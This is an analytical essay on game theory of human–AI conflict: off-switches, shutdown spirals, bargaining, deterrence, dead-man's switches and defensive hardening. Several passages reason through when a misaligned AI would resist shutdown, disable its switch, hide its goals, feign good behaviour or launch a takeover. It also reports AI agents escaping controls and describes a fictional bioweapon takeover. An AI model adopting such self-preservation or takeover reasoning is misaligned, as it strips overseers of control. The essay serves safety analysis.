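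Salib and Goldstein consider giving AIs a legal right not to be permanently switched off or deleted. The AI's payoffs would then be the same as in this game of chicken, but the humans' payoffs would not. Humans could still make the AI work for them, which would give humans 3,500 and the AI 1,500. The AI would obey, because fighting would get it only 1,000. But if humans left the AI alone, it would attack them, because attacking would get it 5,000 and leaving them alone would get it 3,000.

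A right not to be shut down would also be fragile. If a lone attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans and the AI would have only 3,999 to divide. The AI needs more than 1,000 to obey, and humans need more than 3,000 to prefer this arrangement to leaving the AI alone, so no division satisfies both. The AI might also doubt that humans would respect the right, since they would gain by violating it. Salib and Goldstein conclude that the right would not reliably keep the peace, and they put more hope in contract rights.

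*From Conflict to Coexistence* also arrives at an assurance game, but through economic dependence. With moderate integration, the AI would get 3,500 from peace and 4,000 from a lone attack. It still attacks, and humans, who would otherwise prefer peace, attack because they expect this. With deep integration, the AI relies on people to maintain its data centres and extract raw materials, so it would get 4,000 from peace and only 3,000 from a lone attack. Since mutual attack would give it 500, it attacks only if it thinks the chance of a human attack is above two-thirds. The figures are made up, so they can't show how much dependence would be enough, but they suggest that a little may achieve nothing. An AI that could soon run its own power stations and mines would also have less reason to keep the peace.

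### How fear of shutdown feeds on itself

In an assurance game, a false belief can start a war that neither side wants. Saklakov finds much the same thing in his model of an AI facing shutdown. He defines the AI's confrontation incentive, Δ (delta), as the value of attacking at once minus the value of never attacking:

Δ = [γr / (1 − γ) − C] − r / (1 − γ(1 − p))

These are the two sides of his earlier inequality, where r is the reward per step, γ is the AI's patience, C is the cost of attacking and p is the chance of shutdown per step. If Δ is positive, the AI gains by attacking.

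Saklakov then lets humans respond. They can trust the AI or shut it down preemptively, and each side knows the other's incentives. If Δ is zero or more, there is no stable peace. Humans can see that the AI would lose nothing by betraying them, so they move against it, and the AI can see that they will. If Δ is negative, peace can be stable, because the AI does worse by fighting and humans would lose a useful system by shutting it down. But each side might still attack because it expects the other to.

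The equilibrium result treats Δ as fixed, but Saklakov notes that an AI which expects people to attack it will in effect face a higher p, and therefore a higher Δ. Take a patient AI (γ = 0.99) that earns 1 per step and would lose 20 by attacking. If it expects a 0.1% chance of shutdown at each step, Δ is about −12 and it prefers to cooperate. If its operators then become nervous and it comes to expect a 0.5% chance, Δ rises to about +12 and it prefers to attack. The operators' fear was unfounded at first, but it gave the AI a reason to attack. If they realise this and prepare to shut it down at the next step, Δ rises to 78.

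Reassurance can have the opposite effect, because Δ would become negative again if this AI were convinced that its chance of shutdown was below about 0.27% per step. But Saklakov argues that calculating Δ exactly may be computationally intractable for a complex system, so people would have to act on a guess. They might shut down an AI that had no intention of attacking, and an AI that foresaw this would gain a reason to attack.

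This spiral depends on the AI being able to win. Saklakov assumes that every attack succeeds, but he says that controls strong enough to make an attack fail would turn Δ negative. The AI would then have no reason to attack first, however nervous people were.

### Why not make a deal?

If war would be so destructive, the two sides could try to negotiate. In his own paper on war between AI and humanity, Goldstein treats negotiation as the normal outcome of a conflict and asks what might prevent it.

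He uses a standard model from the study of war, in which two sides divide a pot of resources worth 1. Suppose an AI has a 50% chance of winning a war that would destroy 20% of the pot. Fighting is then worth

0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4

to the AI. It should accept any deal that gives it more than 0.4. Humans face the same odds and should also accept anything above 0.4. A fifty-fifty split therefore beats war for both sides, as does any other split that leaves each with more than 0.4.

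A deal becomes impossible if the two sides disagree enough about who would win. If the AI puts its chance of winning at 80%, it will demand at least 0.64. If humans put theirs at 70%, they will demand at least 0.56, and the two demands add up to more than the pot. Goldstein thinks such disagreement is especially likely between humans and AIs. They have no previous wars to learn from, and a score on an AI benchmark does not translate into a chance of victory. He also expects many people to be overconfident because they will assume that AIs will always be docile.

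An off-switch could worsen a disagreement between people and an AI about who would win a conflict. People might feel sure of winning because they have the switch, while the AI has secretly found a way around it. The AI could correct their mistake only by revealing the workaround, and they would then fix the switch.

Even if both sides agree on the odds of winning a war, they may not trust each other to keep a deal. Goldstein expects this commitment problem to arise because AIs will keep getting more powerful. Suppose the AI has a 10% chance of winning a war this year but will have a 90% chance next year. The pot is worth 1 in each year, and a war this year would destroy 20% of it in both years and give the winner the rest. If humans fight now, they can expect 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 per year, or 1.44 in total. If they wait, the AI could expect 0.72 next year by fighting, so it will leave them at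 most 0.28. Even if the AI gave them the whole pot this year, they would get only 1.28 in total, so they do better to fight now.

The AI would promise to take less next year, but nothing could hold it to that promise once it was strong. If its chance of winning were going to rise only to 50%, humans could get up to 0.6 next year and a deal would be possible. The deal fails because the shift in power is too large. A fast shift also makes a deal harder, because the weakening side has less time to find allies or negotiate. Goldstein expects large and possibly sudden shifts, since AI improves with more data and computing power, new abilities sometimes appear without warning, and AIs may help to build better AIs. The AI might attack first, while it is still the weaker side, because it knows that humans have a reason to attack before it grows stronger.

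Goldstein argues that a bargain over an off-switch is a bargain over power. He compares it to a dispute over strategic high ground such as the Golan Heights, which Israel captured from Syria in 1967. Whoever holds the ground will be stronger in the next war, so it is hard to trade away. Suppose an AI with a 50% chance of winning agrees to an off-switch that cuts its chance to 10%. Fighting was worth 0.4 to it before the agreement and 0.08 afterwards. Whatever humans had promised, they could then offer it 0.1 and it would have to accept. An AI that foresaw this would refuse the switch.

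The same reasoning applies to people who already have a switch. If they give it up in exchange for the AI's good behavior, they can no longer enforce the bargain. Weakening the switch instead helps less than one might expect, because a slightly weaker switch only slightly reduces the shift in power.

### Could an AI want to keep its off-switch?

All of these arguments assume that the AI would be better off without the switch. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors describe a robot for which this is false. It is trying to do what a person wants but isn't sure what that is. The robot can act at once, bypassing the person, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait, leaving the person free to switch it off.

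Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that its plan is worth 10 to the person and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once is worth 6 − 4 = 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot waits, and the person knows whether the plan is good, the person will allow a good plan and stop a bad one. Waiting is then worth 6 on average, so the robot wants to keep the switch, because the person's decision whether to press it is useful information about the plan.

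This works only if the robot is uncertain and the person is fairly rational. If the person judged correctly 90% of the time, waiting would still be worth 5. But if the robot became 95% confident that the plan was good, acting at once would be worth 9 and waiting 8.5, because the person would be more likely to stop a good plan by mistake than to catch a bad one. The robot would then do better by disabling the switch, even though it would still be trying to help.

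*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) extends the model to cases where the person and the AI each see only part of the situation, and finds that this gives the AI new incentives to disable its switch. For instance, the AI might have read a log showing that a strange-looking command is safe, while the person has not seen the log and would stop the command. Simple attempts to make the AI more willing to defer can backfire.

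The larger problem is that *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) assumes the robot already has the right goal, which is to maximise the human's utility. A misaligned AI has some other goal, so it might be very unsure what people want and still have no use for the answer. If it wants to build as many data centres as possible, seeing a person reach for the switch would teach it that the person dislikes data centres, but it would want them just as much. It might keep the switch if it thought people could spot mistakes in its plans, but it would have no reason to let them stop a plan that was working.

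Developers could try to program the AI to obey a shutdown command regardless of its goals. Ryan Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) considers this for AIs that learn what people want by observing human behavior. An AI that always obeys the command may still act to prevent people from giving it, by avoiding situations where they could. If the AI gets a large reward for shutting down, it may shut down when nobody wants it to. Giving it exactly the same reward for shutting down as for continuing would make it indifferent between the two, but then even a trivial gain from avoiding the command would be enough to make it do so.

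The off-switch game therefore describes a kind of AI that developers might aim to build. An AI that was unsure whether its goals were right, and trusted people to correct them, would have much less reason to strike first. But such an AI would already be close to aligned, and the question about lethality concerns misaligned AIs.

### Switches that work

A good enough off-switch could keep the peace even if the AI objected to it. Salib and Goldstein do not regard a system as a strategic threat if people can reliably control it, however much its goals conflict with human goals. Their example is GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in 2023, which people could turn off instantly. An AI in that position may have good reason to want the switch gone, but it can't get the payoff of 5,000 by attacking, because people would turn it off as soon as they noticed the attack.

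Saklakov's model assumes that attacks always succeed. If a failed attack ends in shutdown instead, the model can show how reliable an off-switch has to be to deter one. Take the same patient AI, which loses 20 by attacking whether or not it wins. If it faces a 1% chance of shutdown per step, it attacks only if its chance of success is above about 71%. If it is certain that people will shut it down at the next step, the threshold falls to about 21%, so a switch that stopped four out of five attacks would still deter it.

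That last result depends on attacking having a downside in itself. Without that downside, a 2% chance of success would be enough reason for the AI to attack. People who intend to shut an AI down soon therefore need a much more reliable switch than people who intend to leave it running.

An AI therefore has more reason to attack if people are likely to switch it off even when it is behaving well, and less reason if the switch is likely to work against an attack. The worst case is a company that retires its models every few months but could not find every copy of one that escaped. A switch that people rarely used without good cause, and that nearly always worked, would give an AI very little reason to attack.

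Salib and Goldstein discuss proposals for a global "kill switch", a set of protocols for shutting down every copy of a dangerous AI, but concede that it may be infeasible. The switch would also have to keep working as the AI became more capable. An AI that could not beat it today might behave well and wait, or quietly look for ways to weaken it. If people noticed the switch becoming less reliable, they would have a reason to use it while they still could, and the AI would have a reason to act before they did.

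## Would threats of retaliation or a dead-man's switch deter an AI?

People who cannot stop an AI's attack might still be able to retaliate. The threat of retaliation can prevent the attack only if the AI knows about the threat, believes that people can and will carry it out, cares about what it would lose, and expects to keep it by not attacking.

A rough formula combines these conditions. Let b be the AI's estimate of the chance that it suffers the punishment if it attacks, and s its estimate of the chance that it suffers the same loss even if it behaves. If the loss would cost it H and a takeover would gain it G, the threat works when

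(b − s)H > G

Suppose the threatened loss, H, is 100. An AI that puts its chance of suffering that loss at 70% if it attempts a takeover (b) and 10% if it doesn't (s) will pass up any takeover worth less than 60. If it has never heard of the threat, or doesn't believe it, b is no higher than s and the threat doesn't deter it. Nor does the threat deter an AI that expects the loss whatever it does, like a robber who already faces the death penalty.

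### Knowing about a threat and believing it

Wittkotter and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Principles for new ASI Safety Paradigms*, want people to have a credible ability to destroy any artificial superintelligence. They acknowledge that no chess or Go program had ever learned to understand deterrence on its own. Current language models can discuss deterrence fluently, but that does not mean they yield to it. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), AI models played opposing sides in simulated nuclear crises, and opponents backed down after only 25% of 268 nuclear-level actions.

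A threat also needs a clear rule. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says that a state trying to deter other states has to set red lines that it can monitor and has clearly communicated, which could include training a model with some advanced level of cyber ability. For an AI, the line might be copying itself to an outside server. A vague rule like "Don't become too powerful" would be hard to obey even for an AI that wanted to.

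People would also have to notice when an AI broke the rules. Wittkotter and Yampolskiy suggest random, hidden checks, so that the AI never knows which of its actions people are watching. If people caught an AI, it could earn a pardon by confessing everything it had done, but they would terminate it if it left out an offence they had evidence of. For this to work, the AI would have to trust the offer of a pardon, and an AI that had been planning a takeover would have good reason not to.

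It is harder to make an AI believe a threat than to make sure it knows about the threat. Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, describes a misaligned AI that wants zinc, which people own. It can buy the zinc or steal it. If it steals, people can either let the theft pass or take the zinc back and punish the AI, for instance by capping its electricity or cutting off its internet access. The AI would most like to steal the zinc without being punished, but it would rather buy it than steal it and be punished.

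Whether the threat deters the AI then depends on how much people would lose by carrying it out. Suppose they lose 10 from the theft. If they would lose 5 by punishing the AI, they will punish it, and the AI, expecting this, buys the zinc. If they would lose 15, perhaps because banks and hospitals rely on the AI, they will let the theft pass, and the AI steals. Even a severe punishment would not deter the AI in the second case, because it knows people won't carry it out.

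Wittkotter and Yampolskiy also worry that officials who feared losing an AI's services might not dare to enforce the law against it. They propose that every service an AI provides should have a basic version that works when the AI is off. This might make threats to punish an AI more credible than building weapons would, because people would lose less by carrying them out.

Thompson's result does not apply straightforwardly to a takeover. Losing the world would be so harmful that almost any punishment would be worth carrying out if it reversed the takeover, but a punishment that came too late to do so would achieve only revenge. Thompson also concludes that sanctions never make sense against an AI far stronger than any government, since it could evade or undo them.

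### What could people destroy that an AI values?

An AI that values its own operation only because it serves a goal has little reason to care about losing one data centre if a copy elsewhere can do the job. Even cutting the power everywhere might not be enough, because an AI could restart from stored files when the power came back. Wittkotter and Yampolskiy therefore treat the AI's memory as the main target. To deter such an AI, a threat has to reach nearly every copy, or something that all the copies need.

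Which threats would deter an AI depends on its goal. An AI that wants to prove theorems needs computing power, so losing the world's chip factories could set it back by many years. One that wants to maximise a particular company's revenue would lose everything if the company ceased to exist. An AI that cares about the next million years might regard rebuilding the chip industry as a short delay, provided that some copy of it survived to do it, but permanent destruction would be a huge loss because it would lose so much time.

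People would have to guess which of these they were dealing with, and a misaligned AI might hide its goals because people would use the information against it.

A more awkward problem is that people often need the same things an AI needs most, such as electricity, chips and communications. A threat to destroy these may deter the AI more than a threat to a single server, but carrying it out would also harm people much more.

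*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND paper, examines three ways the United States could respond, alone and at short notice, to a hostile AI that had spread around the world and posed an imminent, catastrophic threat.

| Option | Why it might fail | Harm to people |
|---|---|---|
| Setting off nuclear weapons in space to damage electronics with an electromagnetic pulse | Buildings and surge protection might shield the computers | Massive damage to power and communications, and a risk of nuclear retaliation by other states |
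| Shutting down the internet | There are too many alternative routes, and a shutdown would contain the AI without destroying it | Severe disruption to finance, public safety, traffic control and other essential services |
| Releasing specialised AI tools to compete with the hostile AI for computing power or to hunt it down | The tools are speculative, and a capable AI might defeat them | Less direct damage, but people might lose control of the tools |

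Vermeer concluded that existing technical options were unlikely to work reliably. He thought this made prevention even more important, and he urged governments to plan together before a crisis. He gave no death toll for any of the options, but the first could kill a great many people even if no other country responded, because a long power failure across a continent would stop water pumps and hospital equipment.

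The electromagnetic pulse might even help the AI. If it had backups or shielded robots, it could recover while people still lacked the computers and power needed to fight it. The pulse would also look exactly like a preemptive nuclear strike to other nuclear states, unless Washington had convinced them otherwise beforehand.

Vermeer asked how to defeat an AI and explicitly left out ways to deter, coerce or persuade one. He also left out local measures, such as cutting power to a data centre, and assumed an AI that could survive without human maintainers, so his scenario is close to the hardest case. Still, measures that probably won't work and would do enormous harm to the people using them make poor threats. An AI could reasonably expect a government to hesitate before shutting down the internet, and to keep hesitating while officials argued over whether an attack was under way.

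The specialised tools look better as a deterrent because people would suffer less from using them. Vermeer notes that a hunting AI could have whole data centres to itself while its target had to scavenge for computing power. But the tools might need a lot of independence to win, and that independence would make them hard to control.

### Can people promise to spare an AI?

A threat includes a promise not to punish the target if it behaves. Wittkotter and Yampolskiy try to make this promise believable with protected storage sites called shelters. An AI that obeyed the rules could keep a backup there and be restored from it after a general purge. They hope shelters would also encourage hidden AIs to come forward and accept human law.

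In the formula, a shelter lowers s. It could also lower H if an AI that attacked could hide a backup there and so expect to come back after its punishment. People would therefore need to know which AI had attacked, which might be difficult if several were working together. The people who run the shelters could also still delete the backups at any time.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines the similar problem of how the United States could credibly promise not to trample its adversaries if powerful AI gave it a decisive advantage. This would be hard if the adversaries were already confident that it would trample them. If they were unsure, even imperfect reassurance might keep them from starting a preventive war. By the same reasoning, shelters would do most to sway an AI that was still undecided about people.

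### Threats against the people who build AI

It is easier to see how threats could influence states and companies. Their leaders understand threats, have cities, money or freedom to lose, and may reasonably expect to keep them if they comply. Wittkotter and Yampolskiy point out that if criminals or a government were using a superintelligence as a tool, threatening the tool would be useless, and the threats would have to target the people using it.

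One proposal is for states to threaten to sabotage any rival that tries to build a dominant AI. If this worked, it would make a dangerous AI less likely to exist. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) doubts that it would work for long, because hardware and algorithms will keep improving. It also warns that the threats could lead to escalation, though it accepts that an unrestrained race could too. Deterrence might also make misalignment worse, because each state would want AI systems that strongly favoured its own side while policing its rivals. States might train their systems that way even without deterrence.

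Threats to retaliate against people depend on identifying who is responsible. In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) report on an exercise they ran four times, in which participants played senior American officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Officials in a real attack might not know whether the agents were rogue or were following a government's orders. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* warns that AI could make cyberattacks and biological weapons much harder to trace, and that threats deter only aggressors who think they might be caught. Punishing an innocent state by mistake could be disastrous, since it might start a war that left both countries less able to deal with the AI.

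A threat that restrains a government may have the wrong effect on the government's AI. If the AI learns that foreign saboteurs will destroy it unless its owners stop the project, and the owners do not intend to stop, it will expect to be destroyed however well it behaves.

### What should set off a dead-man's switch?

An AI might doubt that anyone would retaliate after losing. A dead-man's switch addresses this doubt by taking the decision away from the survivors. Wittkotter and Yampolskiy also see it as a safeguard against an AI that kills or bribes the few people authorized to act. In their design, every computer contains a component that checks for a regular all-clear signal. If the signal stops, the component shuts the AI out of that machine, ideally without disturbing the machine's other functions.

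Whether a dead-man's switch deters an AI depends largely on whether it fires when people die or when they lose control. The table shows an AI's payoffs, using invented numbers. A lethal takeover is worth slightly more to this AI than a bloodless one, because it wouldn't have to guard the survivors. The punishment reduces its payoff by 70.

| | Leave people in charge | Bloodless takeover | Lethal takeover |
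|---|---|---|---|
| No switch | 60 | 80 | **90** |
| Switch fires if people die | 60 | **80** | 20 |
| Switch fires if people lose control | **60** | 10 | 20 |

With no switch, the AI kills people and gets a payoff of 90. If the switch fires when people die, the AI takes over without killing them and gets 80. If the switch fires when people lose control, the AI leaves them in charge and gets 60. The third result is the best for people but also the least secure. If the AI can disable the switch first, it would give up as much as 30 to remove the one that protects human control, but only 10 to remove the one that protects lives.

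If disabling either switch lowers the AI's payoff by 15, the AI leaves the first switch in place and takes over without killing anyone. It disables the second switch and then kills people, for a payoff of 75. The second switch is more ambitious, but it leads to the worse outcome unless it is much harder to disable. If the AI already preferred a bloodless takeover, the first switch would change nothing, and the second would help only if the AI did not disable it.

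Loss of control is also hard to measure. Sensors might detect a nuclear explosion or a sudden drop in the number of people answering a daily call. It is much less clear how they would detect an AI that had gradually won over ministers and company directors, because those people would keep sending the all-clear. A switch triggered by deaths needs a threshold, and an AI might keep the number of deaths just below it.

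A dead-man's switch that wrecked the power grid after a bloodless takeover could kill people whom the AI had spared. Wittkotter and Yampolskiy's switch would avoid this if it worked as they intend, but every country would have to require the hardware, and people would have to refit or destroy older devices. A switch that governments could build quickly would probably do a larger share of its damage to people.

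### The doomsday machine and Perimeter

In his 1960 book *On Thermonuclear War*, the RAND strategist Herman Kahn imagined an extreme form of automatic retaliation, a doomsday machine that could destroy all human life. A computer connected to sensors across the United States would set it off if, say, five nuclear bombs exploded there. Kahn thought that a good deterrent should be frightening, certain to respond, persuasive, cheap, resistant to accidents and controllable. The machine did well on most of these criteria, but he rejected it because it was not controllable and would automatically kill everyone if deterrence failed.

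Kahn's machine would be even less suitable against an AI. It would deter human attackers because they would die too, but a misaligned AI might not mind if the machine killed all the humans and left the data centres running. To deter an AI, the machine would have to destroy whatever the AI needed, which would not require killing anyone.

The Soviet Union built a less extreme system called Perimeter, or "dead hand", which went into service in the mid-1980s. By most accounts, people had to activate it during a crisis. It then monitored Soviet territory for signs of nuclear explosions and checked its connections to the military leadership. If it detected explosions and could not reach the leaders, it gave officers in a protected bunker the power to launch the remaining missiles. One important difference from Kahn's machine is that those officers still had to decide whether to launch.

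The Soviet government also kept Perimeter secret, and a switch can't deter an enemy who doesn't know it exists. The outside world learned of it only in the 1990s. Stanley Kubrick satirized this problem in his 1964 film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union has built a doomsday machine but not yet announced it. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on Perimeter, later argued that it gave Soviet leaders less reason to launch at the first unclear warning, because they knew retaliation would follow even if they died. Perimeter may therefore have restrained Soviet leaders more than it deterred their enemy.

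Announcing a switch lets an AI look for ways to disable it. The sensible compromise is to announce that switches exist, and perhaps demonstrate one, but hide how many there are and where, as navies do with missile submarines. Those details would be harder to hide from an AI that reads much of what people write. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* criticizes the current practice of training AI systems on the methods used to detect malicious behavior and on public discussions of how to counter it, and compares this to handing an adversary the war plans.

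False alarms would become more dangerous as the punishment became more severe. A switch with a 0.5% chance of going off by mistake each year would have about a 22% chance of doing so at least once in 50 years. If firing it would kill 100 million people, false alarms would cause about 22 million expected deaths, and the switch would have to prevent more than that to be worth having. Even an AI with no plans to attack would have a reason to disable a switch it thought unreliable.

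Milder automatic systems are easier to justify. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". The company overhauled its response system after its AI agents escaped their intended controls and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI platform. Shutting down a few agents by mistake might waste work and annoy customers, so OpenAI can use a fairly sensitive trigger. But the threat of a brief shutdown would do little to deter an AI that did not much mind one.

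### Human labour as a dead-man's switch

An AI's dependence on people may already act as a dead-man's switch, though nobody designed it to. AI Impacts, a research group, argues this in reply to the idea that a hostile AI might kill everyone in the same second. If that happened today, the AI would soon struggle to keep running, because people run the power stations, replace the parts that break and make the replacements. Advanced AI chips last about five to seven years, and making new ones requires one of the most complicated supply chains in the world. Much of the necessary knowledge exists only in the minds of engineers, who learned it through apprenticeship and experience.

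A clever AI might work out how to do all this itself. AI Impacts replies that it would be risking its future on untested skills. If it tested them first, people could notice, since running a chip factory is much harder to hide than a bad intention. Capable robot hands wouldn't be enough either, because making computer chips takes know-how that most people lack.

This switch needs no sensors, has no false alarms, and harms no one unless people are already dying. The AI doesn't have to believe that survivors would retaliate, because the lights will go out whether or not they want revenge. But like any switch that responds to deaths, it does little to prevent a bloodless takeover. An AI could persuade or force the engineers to keep working, although AI Impacts thinks this would be difficult because they are spread across so many countries.

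It also protects fewer people than it seems to. An AI would need the workers who kept its machines running and the people who fed and housed them, but it might not need the other billions. A commenter on the AI Impacts essay complained that it overstated the difficulties because it didn't try to solve them from the AI's point of view. For instance, an AI that could get by on a tenth of the world's chips could keep the rest as spares, giving it longer to learn to make new ones.

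Thompson's economics shows how this protection depends on patience and automation. When an AI is so strong that people can neither punish it nor flee, he argues, it may still choose to tax them rather than take everything, because people with nothing left would produce less for it to take later. Let S be what the AI gets by taking everything at once, T what it gets each period by taxing, and s what it gets in each later period after taking everything. Let δ, between 0 and 1, be its patience. It prefers to tax when

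δ ≥ (S − T) / (S − s)

The same calculation applies to killing everyone, if s is what the AI could produce by itself afterward. Suppose S is 100 and T is 40.

| What the AI could produce alone each period (s) | Patience it needs to prefer keeping people alive |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.67 |
| 30 | 0.86 |
| 39 | 0.98 |
| 40 or more | no amount is enough |

As robots take over power stations, mines and chip factories, s rises and the protection fades. The protection can disappear well before machines can do everything people do, because the AI only has to produce as much without people as it could get by taxing them. Thompson expects people to remain useful because an AI would have better things to do with its time than make zinc. That might be true for a while, but people also take up land and energy, and an AI could decide that robots would make better use of both.

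Patience matters because an AI that cared only about the near future would take everything now. Thompson therefore warns that training AIs to have short-term goals, which some researchers recommend to make them less interested in power, could backfire if they became powerful anyway. AI Impacts grants that its argument doesn't apply to an AI without long-term goals, but thinks such an AI would also have less reason to kill everyone.

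Thompson also suggests a threat that people could make against an AI that has only one opportunity to take what they have. The AI can't steal goods that nobody has made yet, so people could threaten to produce only enough to live on. The AI might then pay them in advance to produce more. This kind of strike would work only if enough people joined, and only while the AI still wanted what they made.

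Governments could slow the erosion of AI's dependence on people by requiring human involvement in power stations, chip factories and data centres, but companies that automate faster than their rivals have a commercial reason to resist. An AI that wanted to escape this dependence might not have to do anything suspicious, because it could wait for people to automate the work themselves.

### Is a credible threat possible?

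Wittkotter and Yampolskiy think that the ability to destroy a superintelligence could make it accept human law. They point out that deterrence has so far worked between mutually vulnerable nations, and they want to make AI similarly vulnerable while making people less vulnerable. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI*, however, cautions that sanctions, legal liability and even physical force might have little effect on an AI that could sustain itself.

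The two papers describe different situations. In the first, people have already put tamper-resistant switches in almost every computer, so an AI has nowhere safe to go. In the second, the AI has already found somewhere safe. Threats could plausibly work in the first situation and fail in the second. But the world currently looks more like the second, and creating the first would take global agreement and years of work.

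Wittkotter and Yampolskiy expect that during those years an AI would try to disable the switches, move out of reach, or build its own means of destroying humanity so that people would not dare to use theirs. They think its easiest course would be to persuade people to give up the switches. If it built its own doomsday weapon, the result might resemble the Cold War, with each side able to destroy the other. That balance could hold, but people would have given the AI a reason to acquire a weapon that could kill all of them, and the death toll would be far higher if the balance ever failed.

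*Preserving security in a world with powerful AI*, a paper by Los Alamos researchers, recommends more modest preparations: closer monitoring, including experiments on rogue AI in a machine with no outside connections; better secrecy about defensive plans; and trained teams with resources already in place. These would help people catch or stop an AI whether or not it understood threats.

### Agents that ignore threats

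Some decision theorists would add that a sufficiently rational AI might have a policy of ignoring threats. This idea appears in functional decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares set out in 2017. Roughly, an agent that follows the theory makes decisions in whichever way would have the best results, including the effects on others who can predict what it will do.

One of their examples resembles a dead-man's switch. A blackmailer has a program that will publish damaging information about herself and her victim unless the victim pays. She can't stop the program once it is running, so she starts it only if she predicts that the victim will pay. She will therefore never blackmail someone who always refuses to pay. An AI might similarly reason that people wouldn't bother threatening retaliation if they knew it would ignore the threat.

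But a policy of ignoring threats works only if people can predict it. Suppose people gain 100 if their threat prevents an attack and lose 20 if the AI ignores it and they have to retaliate. The threat is worth making unless they are more than about 83% sure that the AI will ignore it. People currently can't be nearly that sure of an AI's policy, and an AI that announced its policy might be bluffing. If people made the threat anyway, the AI would have to give up the policy or suffer the retaliation.

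A dead-man's switch makes an AI's policy of ignoring threats even less useful. If the switch fires only after everyone is dead, people lose nothing by retaliating, so they have no reason to abandon the threat just because it might fail. The expense and the danger of false alarms might still dissuade them from building the switch. People could also commit to retaliating whether or not it did any good. Each side would then want to commit first, and if both committed, the AI would attack and the switch would fire.

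The theory also does not tell an agent to ignore every unpleasant consequence. A threat, in this sense, is something people do only because they hope to change the AI's behavior. People would shut down an attacking AI to save themselves even if they had no hope of deterring it, so the AI has to take that into account like any other fact about its situation. The objection is therefore strongest against purely punitive retaliation and has little force against measures that make an attack fail.

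## Does hardened infrastructure save lives or call forth a heavier attack?

A threat works only if the AI takes notice of it, but hardening, such as fitting air filters to catch viruses, protects people either way. In the formula for expected deaths, hardening lowers both the chance that an attack succeeds and the number of people it kills. An AI that knows this may also decide not to attack.

Most hardening is useless for attacking. People can't destroy a data centre with an air filter or a store of grain, so these are recognisably defensive, which Jervis thought was reassuring. But an AI that can't win with a light attack might prepare a heavier one.

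### Defences against pathogens

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published *AI 2027*, a scenario describing how superhuman AI might arrive. In its darker ending, an AI called Consensus-1 decides in mid-2030 that people are in its way. It releases a dozen quietly spreading biological weapons in major cities, lets them infect almost everyone, and then triggers them with a chemical spray. Most people die within hours. Drones kill the few survivors, such as people in bunkers and sailors on submarines.

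In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argues that the scenario makes takeover far too easy for the AI. He objects that the leading AI gains godlike powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they were, even though medicine in the same scenario has cured cancer by 2029. He thinks that filters, ventilation and germicidal ultraviolet light could cut the spread of airborne disease about fourfold, rapid infection tests could cut it threefold, and strengthening the immune defences of the airways could cut it by a factor of 1.5. Together, these measures would reduce spread 18-fold (4 × 3 × 1.5). That would be enough to stop measles from spreading, since a person with measles infects about 12 to 18 others if nobody is immune.

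The multiplication is valid only if all three defences work, and someone designing a pathogen can choose which ones to defeat. Genetic Literacy Project's *The threat of biological conflict is rising. Are we prepared?* (2024) quotes three writers who call the coronavirus "an unthinking adversary" and warn that thinking adversaries could do much worse. An AI might design a pathogen that the tests don't detect or that a stronger immune system doesn't stop. The table shows what would happen with a pathogen that starts out as contagious as measles. The last column comes from a standard epidemic model in which people take no other precautions.

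| Defences that still work | People infected by each case | Share of people who eventually catch it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | nearly everyone |
| Clean air | 4.5 | about 99% |
| Clean air and stronger immunity | 3 | about 94% |
| Clean air, stronger immunity and testing | 1 | the outbreak dies out |

Partial protection mainly delays the spread of a pathogen this contagious. It does much more against one with an initial reproduction number of 4, which clean air alone could stop.

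People can use extra time only if they know they are under attack. Buterin wants machines that constantly look for unfamiliar genetic sequences in the environment, because ordinary PCR tests detect only what their designers already know about. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), a report on a series of RAND exercises, also proposes better biological surveillance and early warning. These systems would make it much harder to infect the whole world unnoticed, though they wouldn't cure anyone.

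Some attacks would get around most of this. RAND researchers describe a pathogen that replicates and persists in the environment, so people could not wait indoors until it died out. Buterin concedes that his arguments don't cover mosquito-sized killer drones or mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image versions of normal biological molecules). He doubts either could deliver the sudden, clean victory in the scenario.

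His more futuristic ideas are riskier. One is a wearable device that prints medicines and injects them as soon as the wearer is exposed to a new infection. It might work very well, but an AI that hacked it could poison everyone who wore it, whereas a hacked filter just stops filtering.

### Computers, power and food

Buterin also expects defenders to win in cybersecurity eventually. If only an attacker had a superhuman bug-finding AI, they would find plenty of flaws, but software developers with the same tool can find the flaws before releasing the code. He doesn't expect bugs to disappear from unimportant software, but he thinks people could make the systems that keep them alive very secure.

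His evidence is not strong. He extrapolates from a decline in bugs per thousand lines of code, using figures that an AI research tool compiled, and he acknowledges that he is more optimistic than many experts. His argument also leaves a dangerous period before defenders catch up. Still, he has a fair reply to anyone who accepts the rest of *AI 2027*. If a hundred million copies of a superintelligent AI can't write secure code for a water pump, superintelligence may be less powerful than the scenario supposes.

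People can also prepare for cyber defences to fail. In December 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Engineers restored it within hours, largely by going to the substations and operating the equipment by hand. A grid without manual controls might have stayed down much longer. Waterworks can keep their own generators and hand-operated valves, and governments can store grain, as Finland does.

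These measures could save a great many lives in a long blackout, when most deaths would probably come from a lack of clean water, food and medical care. They would do so even if the AI won, unless it then set out to kill the survivors.

### Is a partial failure enough to deter an AI?

Buterin argues only that a high chance of an attack at least partly failing would discourage an AI that already held a powerful position. He doesn't claim that people would fare well in a biological war.

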